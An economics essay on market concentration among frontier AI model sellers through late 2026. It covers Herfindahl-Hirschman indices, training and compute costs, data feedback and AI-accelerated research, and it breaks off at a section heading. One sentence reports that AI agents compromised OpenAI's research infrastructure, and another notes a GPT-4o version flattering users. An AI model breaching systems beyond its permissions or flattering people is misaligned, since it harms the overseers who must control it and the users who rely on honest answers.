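# Will frontier language models be sold by one firm, a few or many? Distillation, open weights and the cloud-computing precedent

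## The market for language models and the measures of concentration

Large language models are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict the next word. The best of them can also answer hard questions, write software and work through long office tasks on their own. A handful of companies sell frontier models, the industry's term for the most capable general-purpose models available at any given date. People disagree about how many such companies there will be in the long run. The number matters to customers because it affects the price, and to investors because they have paid for the data centres. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, an economics working paper, added a political reason: if AI comes to do most cognitive work, whoever controls a concentrated market in it would hold power well beyond the economy.

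### What a model costs and how it earns money

A developer spends most of the money on a model before the first customer pays. It experiments, trains the model on a very large number of chips, and then tunes it for particular uses. These are fixed costs, because they are the same whether one person or a billion people use the finished model. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $130 million for the computing alone in Google's Gemini Ultra, a frontier model of 2023, and such spending on leading systems had been roughly tripling every year. Once the model exists, each answer takes a little more computing, a stage engineers call inference. The marginal cost is the cost of producing one more token (the unit of text by which sellers usually bill, about three quarters of an English word).

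The average cost of running a language model business falls as the firm sells more tokens. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and $2 per million tokens to run. If its owner sells 100 trillion tokens, development adds $10 per million tokens, and the average cost is $12. At 1,000 trillion tokens, the average cost drops to $3. Economists call this economies of scale, and Korinek and Vipra regard language models as a classical example. They also point to economies of scope. The same model can edit copy, check code and plan a holiday, so its development cost is spread across many lines of business.

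A business can connect its own software to a language model through an API, the interface through which programs send requests, and pay by the token. A person or an office can take out a monthly subscription to a chat assistant or a coding tool. In both cases the owner keeps the model's parameters private, which makes it a closed model. A developer can instead publish the trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can download and run the model. Whoever runs such an open-weight model pays for the computing and may owe the developer nothing. Meta's Llama earned no revenue for this reason, as Korinek and Vipra noted, and Meta could afford that because its revenue comes mainly from advertising.

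### Where the market begins and ends

A monopoly is a market with one seller, and an oligopoly is a market with a few, each large enough to affect the price. In a commodity market, sellers' products are so similar that buyers choose on price, and competition pushes the price down towards marginal cost. Prices can be low even when there are few sellers. Korinek and Vipra thought pricing among the leading laboratories in late 2024 was close to Bertrand competition, in which as few as two sellers of identical goods undercut each other until the price covers none of their fixed costs.

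Counting the sellers in a market requires deciding which products belong to it. Competition authorities usually ask whether buyers would switch to another product if the price rose a little. If they would, that product is in the market. For language models, the answer depends on the buyer, because a bank that wants software written overnight and a student who wants help with an essay have different alternatives.

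The leading firm also depends on how the market is defined. Two companies hold 70% of the $34 billion market for coding tools, and one of them has more than half of the whole market, according to *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026). OpenAI led in an August 2026 survey on agent platforms, the toolkits companies use to build programs that carry out multi-step tasks. In the survey, 162 enterprises named their main platform: 33% chose OpenAI, 24% Google and only 11% Anthropic (Marshall, 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, VentureBeat). ServiceNow, which sells workflow software, leads in AI software for IT departments with 91% of the spending, according to SaaStr's *AI Spend Hit $177 Billion This Year* (2026). None of these figures includes consumer chat, which brings in about half of OpenAI's revenue.

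Counting only frontier models also leaves out substantial spending. Ramp handles corporate cards and invoices, so it can see what its customers pay for. Its economist, Kharazian (2026), found in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI accounted for 69.5% of spending in October 2026. Nearly a third went to cheaper models, some of them from the same two firms.

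### The concentration index

The usual measure of market concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each seller's percentage share of the market. For four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10%, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. It is 10,000 for a monopoly and near zero for a market of many tiny sellers. Squaring gives large shares much more weight than small ones, so the leader in this example has 40% of sales but contributes more than half of the index.

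Under the US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, which officials use to judge mergers, a market with a Herfindahl-Hirschman Index above 1,800 is highly concentrated, and a rise of more than 100 points is significant. An older text from the department set the threshold at 2,500 and gave the example of a market with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20%, which has an index of 2,600, just above that threshold.

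Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce it, so 3,000 corresponds to three and a third firms and 1,800 to about five and a half. A market in which one firm holds more than about 42% is highly concentrated regardless of the other firms' shares, because 42.4 squared is roughly 1,800. The threshold is a screen for mergers, and sellers in a market far above it can still lose money.

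### Who sells what in late 2026

In July 2026, PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* listed the leading closed models of five companies: Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini), Meta, and Elon Musk's xAI, which now sells its Grok models as SpaceXAI. Their list prices ranged from $4.25 to $50 per million output tokens.

Chinese companies dominate American enterprise spending on open-weight models. Kimi, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, accounts for 61% of it, DeepSeek for 15%, Zhipu's GLM for 11% and Alibaba's Qwen for 3%. Llama, the most popular American model, accounts for 7%. The figures come from *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of a Menlo Ventures survey. Adding the squares of these shares gives a concentration index above 4,100, which would suggest a market close to monopoly. But anyone can download Kimi and sell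 access to it, so Moonshot has much less control over price than the owner of a closed model with the same share would.

Revenue is the simplest measure of the closed sellers. OpenAI told investors that its revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Anthropic's was about $17 billion. Some of the gap comes from different accounting methods. Anthropic includes what its cloud partners sell, while OpenAI includes only its own portion of the sales made through some partners, according to *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

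The most detailed source on business spending is Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), the latest yearly report from a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. It puts Anthropic's share of enterprise spending on model APIs at 55%, OpenAI's at 31% and Google's at 9%. These shares give an index of 3,025 + 961 + 81 = 4,067. The remaining 5% could add at most 25 points, if one firm held all of it. The index for business API use is therefore more than twice the American threshold, and the market is about as concentrated as one with two and a half equal firms.

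Menlo's stake in Anthropic is one reason to be cautious about those shares, and its sample is another. Menlo's pollster questioned about 400 American decision-makers in September 2026. Their combined AI budgets were a little over $4 billion, or about 2% of the $176.8 billion that Menlo estimates for enterprise AI as a whole. Spending is also very uneven. SaaStr reports that the average company in the survey spent 2.5 times its AI plan while the median company spent 1.2 times, and in Ramp's records 1% of businesses account for 80% of the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. If spending among Menlo's respondents were as concentrated as in Ramp's records, four of them would largely determine the result.

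The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which holds shares in OpenAI, asked large companies a similar question. Its report, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, put OpenAI's share of their spending on models at about 56%. According to eMarketer's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality*, the respondents were 100 chief information officers from Forbes' list of the world's 2,000 largest public companies. They answered around the end of 2025, when Menlo's figure for OpenAI was 27%. Part of the difference may be that Menlo's figure covers only APIs. Still, each investor's survey ranks a company it has invested in first, so neither is reliable evidence of which company leads. Both surveys do show a concentrated market. In a16z's, OpenAI's share alone adds over 3,100 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index.

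Ramp's index uses payment records, so it does not depend on survey answers. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that the index covers more than 85,000 American businesses and counts a company as an adopter if it paid for an AI product during the month. Kharazian found that in October 2026, 44.8% of these businesses paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI. These figures are adoption rates, although newspapers often report such figures as market shares. A company that spends $20 counts the same as one that spends $20 million, as The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* also points out.

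The rates also overlap, so squaring them would be meaningless. Only 56.8% of Ramp's businesses paid for any AI in October, so at least 28.6% must have paid both leaders (44.8 + 40.6 − 56.8). Earlier in 2026, Kharazian reported in *Anthropic's breakout month* that the overlap was 16%, up from 8% a year before. Buyers are adding a second supplier far more often than they are switching.

Usage is a third measure. OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to hundreds of models, publishes how many tokens each one handles. *美国企业支付开源模型费用89%流向中国* (吕, 2026) reports that by the week ending 1 November 2026, Chinese models had handled more of OpenRouter's tokens than American ones for 27 weeks running, and that four of the five most used models were Chinese. These figures leave out large companies that buy directly from a firm such as Anthropic, and developers who go through a middleman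 probably compare prices more than other buyers do. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, by contrast, found no visible loss of business for OpenAI or Anthropic among Ramp's customers.

Open models account for 19% of usage but 4% of spending in Menlo Ventures' figures. Their lower prices explain the gap. 岳 gives average prices of $0.13 per million tokens for open models and $0.70 for closed ones, and at those prices 19% of the tokens comes to about 4% of the money. Someone who thinks the market is already full of cheap alternatives can correctly cite the share of usage, and someone who thinks a few firms dominate it can correctly cite the share of spending.

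### How the lead has moved since 2023

When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. At the end of that year, OpenAI's products took 39% of spending on generative AI and Microsoft's, which ran on OpenAI's models, took 30%. Google had 7%. These three shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 2,500 if Microsoft and OpenAI are counted as separate sellers, or about 4,800 if they are counted as one supplier.

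OpenAI had lost most of its technical lead by November 2024. By then, 16 laboratories had models that beat the original GPT-4 on a public leaderboard where users pick the better of two answers. The top four were so close that users would be expected to prefer OpenAI's best model to fourth-placed Anthropic's only 57.7% of the time. Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding, which Korinek and Vipra took as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could enter the market.

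Customers moved away from OpenAI later. Menlo Ventures (2025) estimated that OpenAI's share of the enterprise market fell from half at the end of 2023 to a quarter by the middle of 2025, behind Anthropic. In Ramp's data, Anthropic did not overtake OpenAI until April 2026, when it reached 34.4% of businesses and OpenAI fell to 32.3% (Axios, *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption*, 2026). Menlo's figures are the longest series, but its measure changes partway from use to spending.

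| Date | Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Index, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | Enterprise market | 50% | not given | not given | 2,500 |
| Mid-2025 | Enterprise usage | 25% | 32% | 20% | 2,130 |
| 2025 | Enterprise API spending | 27% | 40% | 21% | 2,770 |
| September 2026 | Enterprise API spending | 31% | 55% | 9% | 4,067 |

The last two rows are directly comparable. Even if a single unnamed firm held all of the missing 12% in 2025, the index rose by at least 1,150 points in a year, and no merger caused it. Most of the rise comes from Anthropic taking share from Google. The earlier rows are a reason not to extrapolate, because in 2023 one seller also had half the market, then lost half its share in under two years. SpaceXAI may be the next firm to change the ranking. Its share of Ramp's businesses rose by 2.2 percentage points in October alone, and Kharazian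 expects a three-way race that pushes prices down.

People draw three different forecasts from this record. Some expect the cost of staying at the frontier, perhaps together with AI systems that speed up their own development, to leave one or two dominant firms. Others expect three or four firms to keep sharing the market at moderate profits, as Amazon, Microsoft and Google do in cloud computing. A third group expects cheaper models to follow the frontier so closely that all models become commodities. Nicolas (2026) disputes this last view in *The moat is moot* and links it to a Google memo of April 2023 titled "We Have No Moat, and Neither Does OpenAI".

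## The case for one or two dominant firms

### Training costs and the natural-monopoly test

A market is a natural monopoly when one firm can supply it more cheaply than two or more could. Before ChatGPT existed, Berkeley law professor Narechania argued in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022) that products based on machine learning fit this description. Narechania expected economies of scale to keep pushing down the average cost of a query.

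Economists write the test as an inequality:

C(Q1 + Q2) < C(Q1) + C(Q2)

Here C is the cost of producing a given quantity, and Q1 and Q2 are the quantities that two rival firms would sell. Suppose that developing a model costs F and each token then costs c. One firm serving everybody pays F + c(Q1 + Q2). Two firms sharing the same customers pay a total of 2F + c(Q1 + Q2), which is F more. Any business with a fixed cost and a constant marginal cost therefore passes the test, but the practical importance of this depends on how large F is compared with the other costs.

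Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, think the fixed cost of training a model is too small to keep any firm out of the market. They put the cost of training GPT-5 at about $1 billion (they acknowledge this figure is speculative), the cost of inference for ChatGPT's users at about $5 billion, and OpenAI's revenue at more than $10 billion.

Yet these figures still pass the test for a natural monopoly, since one firm would spend 1 + 5 = $6 billion and two firms sharing the same customers would spend 1 + 1 + 5 = $7 billion. The market can afford the second training run, because $10 billion of revenue would cover both firms' costs and leave $3 billion. If revenue held up, it would cover even five training runs.

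Revenue may fall, though. Goldstein and Salib themselves describe a ping-pong ball factory large enough to supply the whole world. If someone builds a second one, the two enter a Bertrand price war and neither owner can recover the cost of the building.

They also point out that when a factory runs out of capacity, a second firm may be able to build the next one more cheaply than the first firm could. This is why airlines and power plants, which looked like natural monopolies, turned out not to be. The argument applies poorly to language models. Serving more customers takes more chips whichever firm does it, but a firm can copy a trained model onto new chips at almost no cost.

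The bigger weakness in the calculation is that $1 billion covers only the training run. Dylan Patel gave a fuller breakdown in August 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*. Patel founded SemiAnalysis, which sells research on chips and data centres to this industry and so gains when people think compute decides everything. He estimates that a leading laboratory has used 50% of its compute for research, meaning experiments with new designs and data mixes, 10% for developing the models it will sell, and 40% for inference.

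If one firm needs 100 units of compute, two firms that split its customers but each match its research need 60 + 60 + 40 = 160. Duplication therefore raises the compute needed by 60%, compared with 17% in Goldstein and Salib's calculation. Research accounts for nearly all of the difference between those percentages. Without research, Patel's split implies 50 units for one firm and 60 for two, an increase of 20%.

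The argument from cost depends on whether a second firm has to repeat the leader's research. Goldstein and Salib believe it does not, because a follower can reproduce a finished method cheaply some months later. If the second firm needed only a fifth of the leader's research, it would need 10 units for research and 10 for development, bringing the two firms' total to 120.

Fixed costs have also been rising, which can reduce the number of firms in an industry even if two or three can afford them today. In *The Intelligence Consolidation*, from early 2025, the blogger tmychow gave the example of chip foundries. The cost of a new plant doubled about every four years, and the number of foundries that could make the advanced chips of the day fell from 26 in the early 2000s to three by 2020. TSMC of Taiwan is now alone at the frontier, with about 67% of the world market.

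For language models, tmychow estimated that a 2028 model would cost $19 billion to train, 300 times GPT-4's roughly $63 million. A data centre able to train it would cost $152–304 billion. Even $152 billion would have used up Microsoft's cash and a year of its free cash flow, so tmychow thought few companies would pay.

Money has been easier to raise than expected. Patel puts the industry's capital spending in 2026 at a little over $1 trillion. The comparison with foundries also depends on larger training runs continuing to produce better models. tmychow accepts this. He expects several specialised sellers if progress slows, and open models to take over if it stops.

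Narechania's later forecasts allow for more than one surviving firm. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found concentration at several layers of the supply chain. *Regulating AI as a Natural Monopoly*, a summary of an interview with Narechania, refers to a "natural monopoly or natural oligopoly". We cannot tell from the inequality which of the two will emerge, because it compares one firm with two and leaves out the price customers pay.

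### Learning from users

A firm could also pull ahead because its customers improve its product. People use the best model, their conversations become training data for a better one, and the better model attracts more people. Narechania thought the first seller in a market would have more recent and more relevant data than any later one. *Neural Network Effects*, the Institute for New Economic Thinking's summary of Korinek and Vipra's paper, includes this loop among the forces that could tip the market towards monopoly. It also notes that network effects are weaker here than in social media, where people join because other people are there.

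Goldstein and Salib reply that user data now matters little. Developers once improved models mainly by training them on more human text, but the most important method today is reinforcement learning. The developer gives the model problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics problems, and lets it make many attempts. When an attempt succeeds, training adjusts the model's parameters to make similar reasoning more likely. Progress then depends on engineers building good practice environments, which a firm can do without customers.

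More user data can even do harm. In April 2025 a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered its users, which Goldstein and Salib blame on too much training on what users liked. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (2026), a law-journal article on the website of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, also calls fears of a data monopoly overstated and warns that early antitrust action could slow innovation.

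This reply works well for mathematics and much of programming, but it is weaker for work where nobody can write an automatic check. Goldstein and Salib give the example of a model learning to be an electrician. Without a dexterous robot, the model might have to watch the job by video and guide a person through it. They doubt that "user data" is the right name for this, but a company with a million electricians among its customers would still have an advantage.

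Office work raises the same problem. In their 2026 essay *Up the Stack*, Narayanan and Kapur say a laboratory could learn from its business customers' data, the software environments in which agents work, step-by-step records of what the agents did, and the customers' private tests. So customers may own some of the best environments for agents to practise in. Most businesses have so far refused to share this material, but Narayanan and Kapur think this could change quickly because a laboratory needs only one willing customer in each sector.

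The loop would be much stronger if models could learn continually, picking up skills from the jobs they do after release. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host and no relation of Dylan Patel, made this point in their conversation. A model with ten times as many users would then get roughly ten times as much practice on real work. Neither Patel said the laboratories have already achieved continual learning, so for now this is a reason the data argument might become persuasive again.

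### Outbidding everyone else for compute

Dylan Patel bases his own case for concentration on who can pay the most for scarce computing capacity. The industry measures this capacity by the electrical power the chips draw, and a megawatt of capacity costs about $10–15 million a year. Covering that cost is no longer hard, because anyone can rent a rack of Nvidia chips, download the weights of the Chinese open model Kimi, and sell tokens through OpenRouter for more than the rack costs.

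Anthropic has earned much more, as much as $50 million per megawatt by Patel's estimate, because customers pay more for a better model. Such margins are new. When OpenAI served GPT-4 on an earlier generation of chips, its revenue did not cover the cost of computing. Now a leading laboratory can spend $10 on inference, take in $50, and put the difference into research and training. If its next model is better again, it earns still more per megawatt and can outbid everyone else for the next data centre.

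OpenAI began 2026 with about 2 gigawatts of computing capacity and Anthropic with a little less, and Patel expected each to pass 5 gigawatts by the end of the year. That growth would be about 30% of all the AI compute added worldwide in 2026. He forecast 40–50% for 2027, based on contracts already signed. He also discussed 70–80% for 2028, but called the underlying goal of 100 gigawatts between the two companies very aggressive.

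These forecasts would give the two companies about 44% of the world's capacity by 2028, measured in electrical power. Patel expects the world to add 30 gigawatts in 2026, 50 in 2027 and 70 in 2028, bringing the total to a little over 200. At the middle of each forecast range, OpenAI and Anthropic would together add 9, 22.5 and 52.5 gigawatts in those years, which makes 88 with the 4 they started from. Patel puts their share above half because newer chips do far more work per watt, and the two companies would hold an outsized share of the newest. If each year's chips did twice as much work per watt as the previous year's, the two companies would have about 61% of the world's processing power.

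His prices also give dollar costs for the totals of 100 and 160 units. If the 40 units of inference are 40 megawatts earning $50 million each, revenue is $2 billion. At $12.5 million per megawatt, a single firm's 100 megawatts would cost $1.25 billion. Two firms that each did the same amount of research would need 160 megawatts between them, which would cost $2 billion and use up all the revenue. Three firms would need 220 megawatts and together lose $750 million.

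This derivation of "one or two" depends heavily on the figures used. Patel also mentioned revenue of $30–40 million per megawatt, and at $35 million the market would support only one firm. If sales doubled while research budgets stayed the same, four firms could break even. But laboratories choose their research budgets, and Patel expects those budgets to keep rising. He thinks laboratories will use a shrinking share of their compute to serve customers, because they expect research to bring larger profits later.

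#### What could stop the bidding

Owners of data centres can see what their capacity is worth to Anthropic. SpaceX has rented some to Anthropic and Google for $25–40 million per megawatt, which Patel says is enough to recover its construction costs within a year. He expects Nvidia and the makers of memory chips to raise their prices too. The table shows how much these prices matter to a laboratory that earns $50 million from each megawatt of inference.

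| Price of a megawatt | Money left over | Research capacity it buys |
|---|---|---|
| $12.5 million | $37.5 million | 3 megawatts |
| $20 million | $30 million | 1.5 megawatts |
| $40 million | $10 million | 0.25 megawatts |

At $40 million, the loop nearly stops. Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 but a loss in the third, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Patel nevertheless expects most capacity to be priced below $20 million at the end of 2027. Most builders have to borrow, and lenders want a signed commitment from a customer before construction starts. The customer can therefore bargain while the builder has nothing else to sell.

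SpaceX and Meta are exceptions because they can build computing capacity on the strength of their own balance sheets and decide afterwards how to use it. Patel describes Meta as hoarding compute and calls the two companies the only plausible candidates for third place. Each can use its capacity to train and sell its own models or rent it to the leaders at a high price. If the leaders keep earning far more from that capacity than SpaceX or Meta could, renting it out is the better business, and the two companies would become suppliers to the leaders instead of rivals.

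Finance sets another limit. Patel's firm projects about $11 trillion of capital spending from 2024 to 2029, of which about $5 trillion would have to be borrowed. The large cloud companies paid for much of the early expansion out of profits, but they now spend everything they earn and borrow more. Meta has paid 5–6% interest, and Patel guesses it would accept 8%. Governments can also slow construction. Patel mentions bans, moratoriums and new charges on data centres in several American states.

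Narayanan and Kapur's more basic objection is that the scarcity of compute is temporary, since investment adds capacity and better algorithms need less of it. Once capacity is plentiful, they argue, a firm gains little from being able to pay the most for it. Patel agrees that supply will respond, but he expects it to take years. The most advanced chips require lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, which use mirrors from Carl Zeiss. Patel expects ASML to make only about 100 of these machines a year by 2030. Dwarkesh Patel found this hard to believe. He estimated that $6 billion invested in chip plants leads to more than $1 trillion of AI revenue over five years, which should give someone enough incentive to make more mirrors.

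Patel also gave evidence against his own case. Apart from ByteDance, the leading Chinese laboratories have at most 100–200 megawatts each, a small fraction of what Anthropic has, but their models are not far behind. He thinks the difference in compute matters little at present. Even for Mythos, Anthropic's most capable model line, the main phase of training used less than 200 megawatts for about two months. Anthropic used the rest of its research capacity for experiments. If rivals can learn the results without repeating them, owning most of the world's compute gives a firm a shorter lead than forecast.

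OpenAI and Anthropic can both outbid every other firm, but neither can clearly outbid the other. The argument therefore supports two dominant firms rather than one, unless one of them finds a way to turn compute into progress much faster than the other.

### AI systems that speed up AI research

Recursive self-improvement could make one firm dominant. A laboratory uses its best model to do some of the research for the next one, which then does more of the research for the one after. Korinek and Vipra called this an "intelligence feedback loop" in 2024 and thought it might let a leader pull far ahead. Patel recalled a recent public argument in which an investor said that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects only one company to be left in the world, and Amodei denied it.

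Such a loop lengthens the leader's lead only if a further condition holds. Suppose that laboratory A is six months ahead of laboratory B, and that each works faster as its own models improve. If B gets the same boost as A on reaching the same level, B follows A's path exactly and stays six months behind.

More progress now fits into those months. At 1.9 times the old pace, six months bring as much as eleven used to. A customer comparing the two products on a given day would see a wider gap and might pay much more for A's, even though B is no further behind in time. The lag itself grows only if A has something that B lacks when it reaches the same stage, such as more chips. If B can rent A's newest model and use it for research, the lag shrinks.

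Evidence that AI speeds up AI research is now fairly good. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, ran a small pilot experiment in which people had eight hours to make a training program run faster. Each person was randomly assigned one of two Anthropic models, the older Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports that those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. A laboratory with sole access to Fable 5 would have had this kind of advantage over one still using Opus 4.6. However, the experiment covered only one task, and improvements in a program's speed are unusually easy to measure.

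OpenAI reported that in October 2026 its agents completed, without human help, 46% of the tasks its researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the improvement may come from choosing tasks better, because researchers had also changed which tasks they delegated (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers*, 2026). The median researcher's daily use of agents was worth $2,400 at list prices.

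The agents' abilities were also uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeeded in 79% of checks on training runs but failed in 75% of coding tasks for inference. This limits how much they can speed up research overall. If agents did half of all research work instantly and people did the other half at the old pace, research would go only twice as fast. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the bottleneck. It names compute as another constraint. Two laboratories with equally good agents will still progress at different speeds if one can run many more experiments.

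OpenAI researchers interviewed for the November figures complained about the agents' judgment. They credited people with a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship this autumn, but said the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

METR has also tried to measure the effect on a whole company. Over 11 weeks its staff examined Anthropic's internal records and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance and saw no obvious bottleneck in the coming year. Estimates of the acceleration range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one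 analyses the benchmarks, and the 1.9 figure drops to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. Anthropic may therefore be speeding up more than its rivals, but the range is too wide to be sure.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative because it wanted to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently thinks its rivals could use what it knows. That fits a market in which a leader has an advantage but can lose it through leaks or publication.

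Narayanan and Kapur do not expect the loop to produce a monopoly. They call it "highly implausible" that one laboratory will suddenly improve its systems so fast that competition ends, and say that a longer paper will give the full argument. Their essay gives some reasons to doubt such a jump. At least three companies have stayed at the frontier, knowledge spreads quickly between them, and they have adopted each major training method at nearly the same time.

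This record is a good reason to doubt that one laboratory will make a discovery the others cannot match. It is weaker evidence against one laboratory pulling ahead gradually. Patel's argument requires only that the leader earn somewhat more from each megawatt than its rivals and spend the difference on research, year after year. The record also comes from a period when people did nearly all the research and could take what they knew to another employer, so it may be a poorer guide to laboratories where AI agents do most of the work.

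### Keeping the best model inside

A laboratory can stop rivals from renting its newest model by not selling access to it. In August 2026 Patel noted that OpenAI had not released Astra and that Anthropic was holding back what people took to be the next Mythos. He believed that the best model in existence had been trained that February. OpenAI has since started selling Astra.

Safety was the main public reason for the delay. On 20 July OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused some training for two weeks. On 7 August it found early signs that Astra might have critical abilities in cyberattacks. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to make safety rules mandatory.

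A firm also has commercial reasons to withhold a new model. Chips that serve customers can't be used for research, and a rival might use the model to catch up. OpenAI's staff also highly value access to the best agents. In a survey of 101 of them, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team for three months of access.

Holding a model back gives the laboratory a head start, because its researchers work with the new model while everyone else works with the old one. This is the extra condition that makes a lag grow. Dwarkesh Patel worries that governments could cause this by accident. If a rule delayed public release by six months but let laboratories use their models internally, the leader could go through several rounds of self-improvement before anyone outside saw the results of the first.

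But a laboratory earns nothing from a model it hasn't released. It has to keep selling its older one while competitors improve theirs, so its revenue per megawatt stalls or falls. It then lacks the money to outbid others for compute and sustain the loop that was supposed to make it dominant. Dylan Patel gave this as one reason the two leaders might miss 100 gigawatts in 2028. He added that American calls for regulation, some from the laboratories themselves, slow the leaders more than they slow the Chinese developers of open models.

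The choice also affects what a monopoly would look like. If compute became worth more inside a laboratory than any customer would pay for it, as Patel thinks possible, the leader might stop selling its best models. Several firms would still compete for customers, but every model on sale would be well behind the leader's best.

To gain a head start, a laboratory must also be able to use the model itself, and safety measures can prevent that too. After OpenAI confined Astra to more secure research systems in August, the computing it used for training and experiments with models of that class fell by a further 59% in a week. Researchers moved most of the freed capacity to weaker models. Patel expects the American government to begin restricting internal use soon. A laboratory under such a rule would lose the revenue and still not get the head start.

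## The case for a few firms with moderate profits

In Dwarkesh Patel's February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei predicted that "three, maybe four" firms would share the market, as in cloud computing, with margins that are neither astronomical nor zero. He predicted this even though he runs one of the two companies that the argument about compute favours most.

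The forecast serves his interests. A monopoly would attract regulators, and he joked that his lawyers never want him to say the word. A market without profits would give investors little reason to fund Anthropic. His argument is still worth considering on its merits because it rests on standard economics that anyone can check.

### Entry costs without network effects

Amodei thinks monopolies such as Facebook's usually come from network effects, and he sees none this strong in language models. He thinks the cost of entry keeps the number of firms small. Someone with $100 billion to invest would also have to bet that a new team could do everything the existing firms have learned to do. If the team succeeded, the extra competition would lower everyone's margins, including its own. A market can therefore stay profitable without attracting more firms.

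He also expects models to differ from each other more than cloud services do. He said Claude, GPT and Gemini have different styles and are good at different kinds of coding. Narayanan and Kapur, however, say that models are largely undifferentiated and that switching costs are low.

Amodei's range for the number of frontier firms has narrowed. In mid-2025 he told John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, that between three and six firms could build frontier models and had the capital to keep going. He thought this was close to the final set. Gavin Baker, an investor, later said on the *All-In* podcast that Amodei expects a single company. Amodei rarely posts on X but answered him there at length in August 2026, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026).

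### Profitable models, unprofitable companies

When Amodei made his forecast, the leading laboratories were losing money. He explained to Collison how a laboratory could lose money even if every model paid for itself. The figures in his explanation are invented for illustration and leave out the cost of inference.

| Year | Revenue from the previous model | Cost of training the next one | Company's result |
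|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | none | $100 million | −$100 million |
| 2024 | $200 million | $1 billion | −$800 million |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | −$8 billion |

Each model earns twice what it cost to train, but the company's losses grow because each new model costs ten times as much as the last. Amodei compared this to a drug company that develops one drug, uses its success to develop ten, and then develops a hundred.

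He gave Dwarkesh Patel a version that includes inference. A model costs $1 billion to train, brings in $4 billion the next year and costs $1 billion to run, which leaves $2 billion. The company also spends $10 billion on the next model that year, so it loses $7 billion for the year.

The losses shrink once training costs stop multiplying. Amodei thinks this growth in costs has to stop eventually, because compute was tripling every year and even an economy transformed by AI might grow by only 10–20%. He imagined a firm at that stage spending $100 billion a year on compute. Half of the compute serves customers and brings in $150 billion, the other half goes to research, and the firm makes a profit of $50 billion.

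*AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, shows how much a firm's ability to cover its compute costs depends on its growth rate. With a gross margin of 50%, a firm that uses half its compute to serve customers earns enough to pay for the other half, as long as its total compute stays the same. But suppose the firm will need three times as much compute next year, half of it for customers, and wants to use that same amount for research today. The research alone would take 1.5 times all the compute it has now.

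Anthropic's finances in 2025 were weaker than those in the examples. Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown*, which relies on projections reported that December, gives revenue of $4.5 billion and spending of $2.7 billion on inference and $4.1 billion on training. That left $1.8 billion after inference, a gross margin of 40%, compared with 75% in Amodei's example. The $1.8 billion may have covered the cost of developing the previous year's models, but it was less than half of what Anthropic spent on training in 2025.

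Amodei blames forecasting for much of the swing between profit and loss. A laboratory orders compute a year or two before it knows how much customers will want. If demand beats the forecast, customers take capacity meant for research and the firm makes a profit. If demand falls short, researchers get the spare chips and the firm may lose money. His $100 billion firm has some room for error because each dollar spent on inference brings in three dollars, so it breaks even if customers use a third of the compute instead of half. But he said that a firm that ordered $1 trillion of compute a year and took in $800 billion would go bankrupt, and that this is why Anthropic did not buy more.

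### How a few firms keep prices above cost

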